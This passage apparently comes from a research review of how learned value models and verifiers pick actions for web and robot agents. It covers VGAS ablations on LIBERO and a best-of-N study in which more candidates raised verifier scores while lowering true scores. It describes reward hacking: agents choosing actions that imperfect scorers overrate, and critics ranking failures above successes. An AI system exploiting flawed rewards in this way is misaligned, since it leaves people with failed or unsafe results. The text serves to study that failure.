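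Using a successful GPT-4.1 run as the reference, Biré and colleagues checked each step of a flight search that the smallest model always failed. The reference action was missing from the proposals in about half of the steps. The value model chose it in 13.6% of steps and passed it over in 36.2%. So when the reference action was available, the value model chose it only 27% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three different actions. The value estimates did not visibly help on this task, but a single task selected for failure is weak evidence of average performance, and other actions may also have worked.

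### A maximum in a robot's target

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, usually in short sequences. *SeeQ* (2026) notes that finding the exact maximum value over all such sequences is intractable. *VGAS* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the maximum over sequences sampled from an imitation policy. It uses this maximum both in the training target and to choose the robot's movements, so it has the full Q-learning loop of bootstrapping and selection.

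The value model learned from only five demonstrations per task. As all of them succeeded, no recorded failure could lower the value of a near miss. The main safeguard is a penalty on distance: the value of any other sequence should equal the demonstrated sequence's target minus an amount that grows with the squared distance between them. Xu and colleagues removed this penalty in an ablation on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

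| Task group | Imitation only | Selection without the penalty | Selection with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 46.0% | 42.6% | 56.2% |
| Object | 45.8% | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Goal | 52.0% | 48.2% | 60.8% |
| Long | 15.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Average | 39.8% | 36.4% | 49.0% |

Choosing among the candidates at random would reproduce the imitation policy. Selection without the penalty did worse than the imitation policy in all four groups, so the value model seems to have scored worse-than-average actions highest. Noise or flat values would not produce this result. It is the strongest sign of the classic failure in any of these agent systems, although Xu and colleagues infer the spurious high values from success rates and did not compare the estimates with actual returns.

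Besides suppressing high values, the penalty gives the model information about which candidates lie closest to a demonstration. A more general penalty on unrecorded actions, added to a simpler value model, raised average success only from 37.9% to 42.2%. The rest of VGAS's gain may come largely from the information about distance. With the distance penalty, success on the Goal tasks rose from 52.0% for one candidate to 60.2% for four and 61.2% for sixteen.

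### When a robot considers more candidates

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how predicted and accurate scores diverge as the number of candidates grows. Their policy proposed up to 75 action sequences at a time for a simulated robot arm. A verifier, here a program that scores candidates, simulated the first five control steps of each sequence and weighted safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out those five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, then the process repeated.

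The researchers introduced errors into the verifier's simulation but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One version added random errors, typically 10 centimetres in each direction, to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers then rescored each chosen sequence with the accurate simulation to get its *clean* score. The experiment covered 60 task settings with ten runs per condition.

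In an apple-placing task with errors in the predicted positions, increasing the number of candidate actions from 5 to 50 kept raising the verifier's score for the chosen actions but lowered their clean score. In a frying-pan task, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196 and lowered the clean score from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the frying-pan task with the faulty verifier, but always did with an accurate one.

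Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the effect clearly. Across all 60 settings and the three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate verifier. The errors removed about half of the possible gain, but having more candidates still helped on average. The errors removed a larger share of the possible improvement in safety. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of runs, compared with 4.5% for the accurate verifier.

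Filtering out candidates that the verifier predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions from the runs with position errors, the robot would still have chosen an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Drawing a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, worked somewhat better than always taking the top one. For example, when the simulated arm responded too weakly, random drawing raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%.

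These results have limited relevance to text agents. Any agent that picks the highest of many imperfect scores will tend to pick overrated actions, but the size of the effect depends on the errors, which the researchers chose here. Their position errors are random, whereas a learned value model is likely to make the same mistake about two nearly identical clicks. Best-of-Q also compared at most eight actions, far fewer than the 75 here. The clean score covers only five control steps, so it is not the true chance of completing the task.

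Khattar and colleagues also cite two robot studies from 2026 that used learned scores. In one, training against a visual critic increased the number of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, because the critic scored some of these failures higher than real successes. In the other, planning with a reward learned from human preferences cut the true return by up to 76%.

### Wrong values, wrong predictions and wrong rewards

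Suppose a web agent clicks a button while trying to book a flight and the task fails. If the expected results page appeared but the agent had little chance of finishing from there, the value estimate was wrong. If a login form appeared instead, the agent's prediction of the next state was wrong. The training reward could also have been wrong. If the judge that assigned the reward accepted bookings with the wrong return date, a high value could be an accurate forecast of the judge's verdict.

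The errors Khattar and colleagues introduced are wrong predictions. They also found cases where the verifier correctly predicted a safety violation but still chose the action because its progress score outweighed the penalty. This fault lies in the reward and can occur even with perfect predictions. Their experiment did not include any errors in learned values.

Digi-Q and Best-of-Q give each action a single score that combines what will happen next with how good that would be, so the score can't separate the first two faults. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the prediction explicit by simulating an agent's episodes with a learned model of the environment. The simulated episodes are used to estimate the agent's average return without running the agent. Researchers could compare the predicted states with real ones, though errors in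 those states would still distort the estimated return.

None of these studies compares an agent's learned action values with the true returns of unfamiliar actions. Bai and colleagues came close by having people label 483 phone states by whether the action made progress. But progress is closer to step correctness than to value, and they shifted the estimated advantages to average zero before the comparison, which would hide a general overestimate. Xu and colleagues tested their values on unseen demonstrations, but measured only how well the values ranked candidate actions by closeness to the expert's action. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a robot's predictions of success on the final outcomes of its policy's episodes, so the predictions may still be inaccurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

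Simulators make the missing measurement possible because researchers can save a state and return to it, as Khattar and colleagues did. From each saved state, researchers could measure the Monte Carlo values of the action with the highest learned value and of a randomly chosen action. Grouping the results by how often similar actions appear in the training data would show whether learned values become too high as actions become less familiar. Live websites can't be reset this way, so the same test would need copies of the sites.
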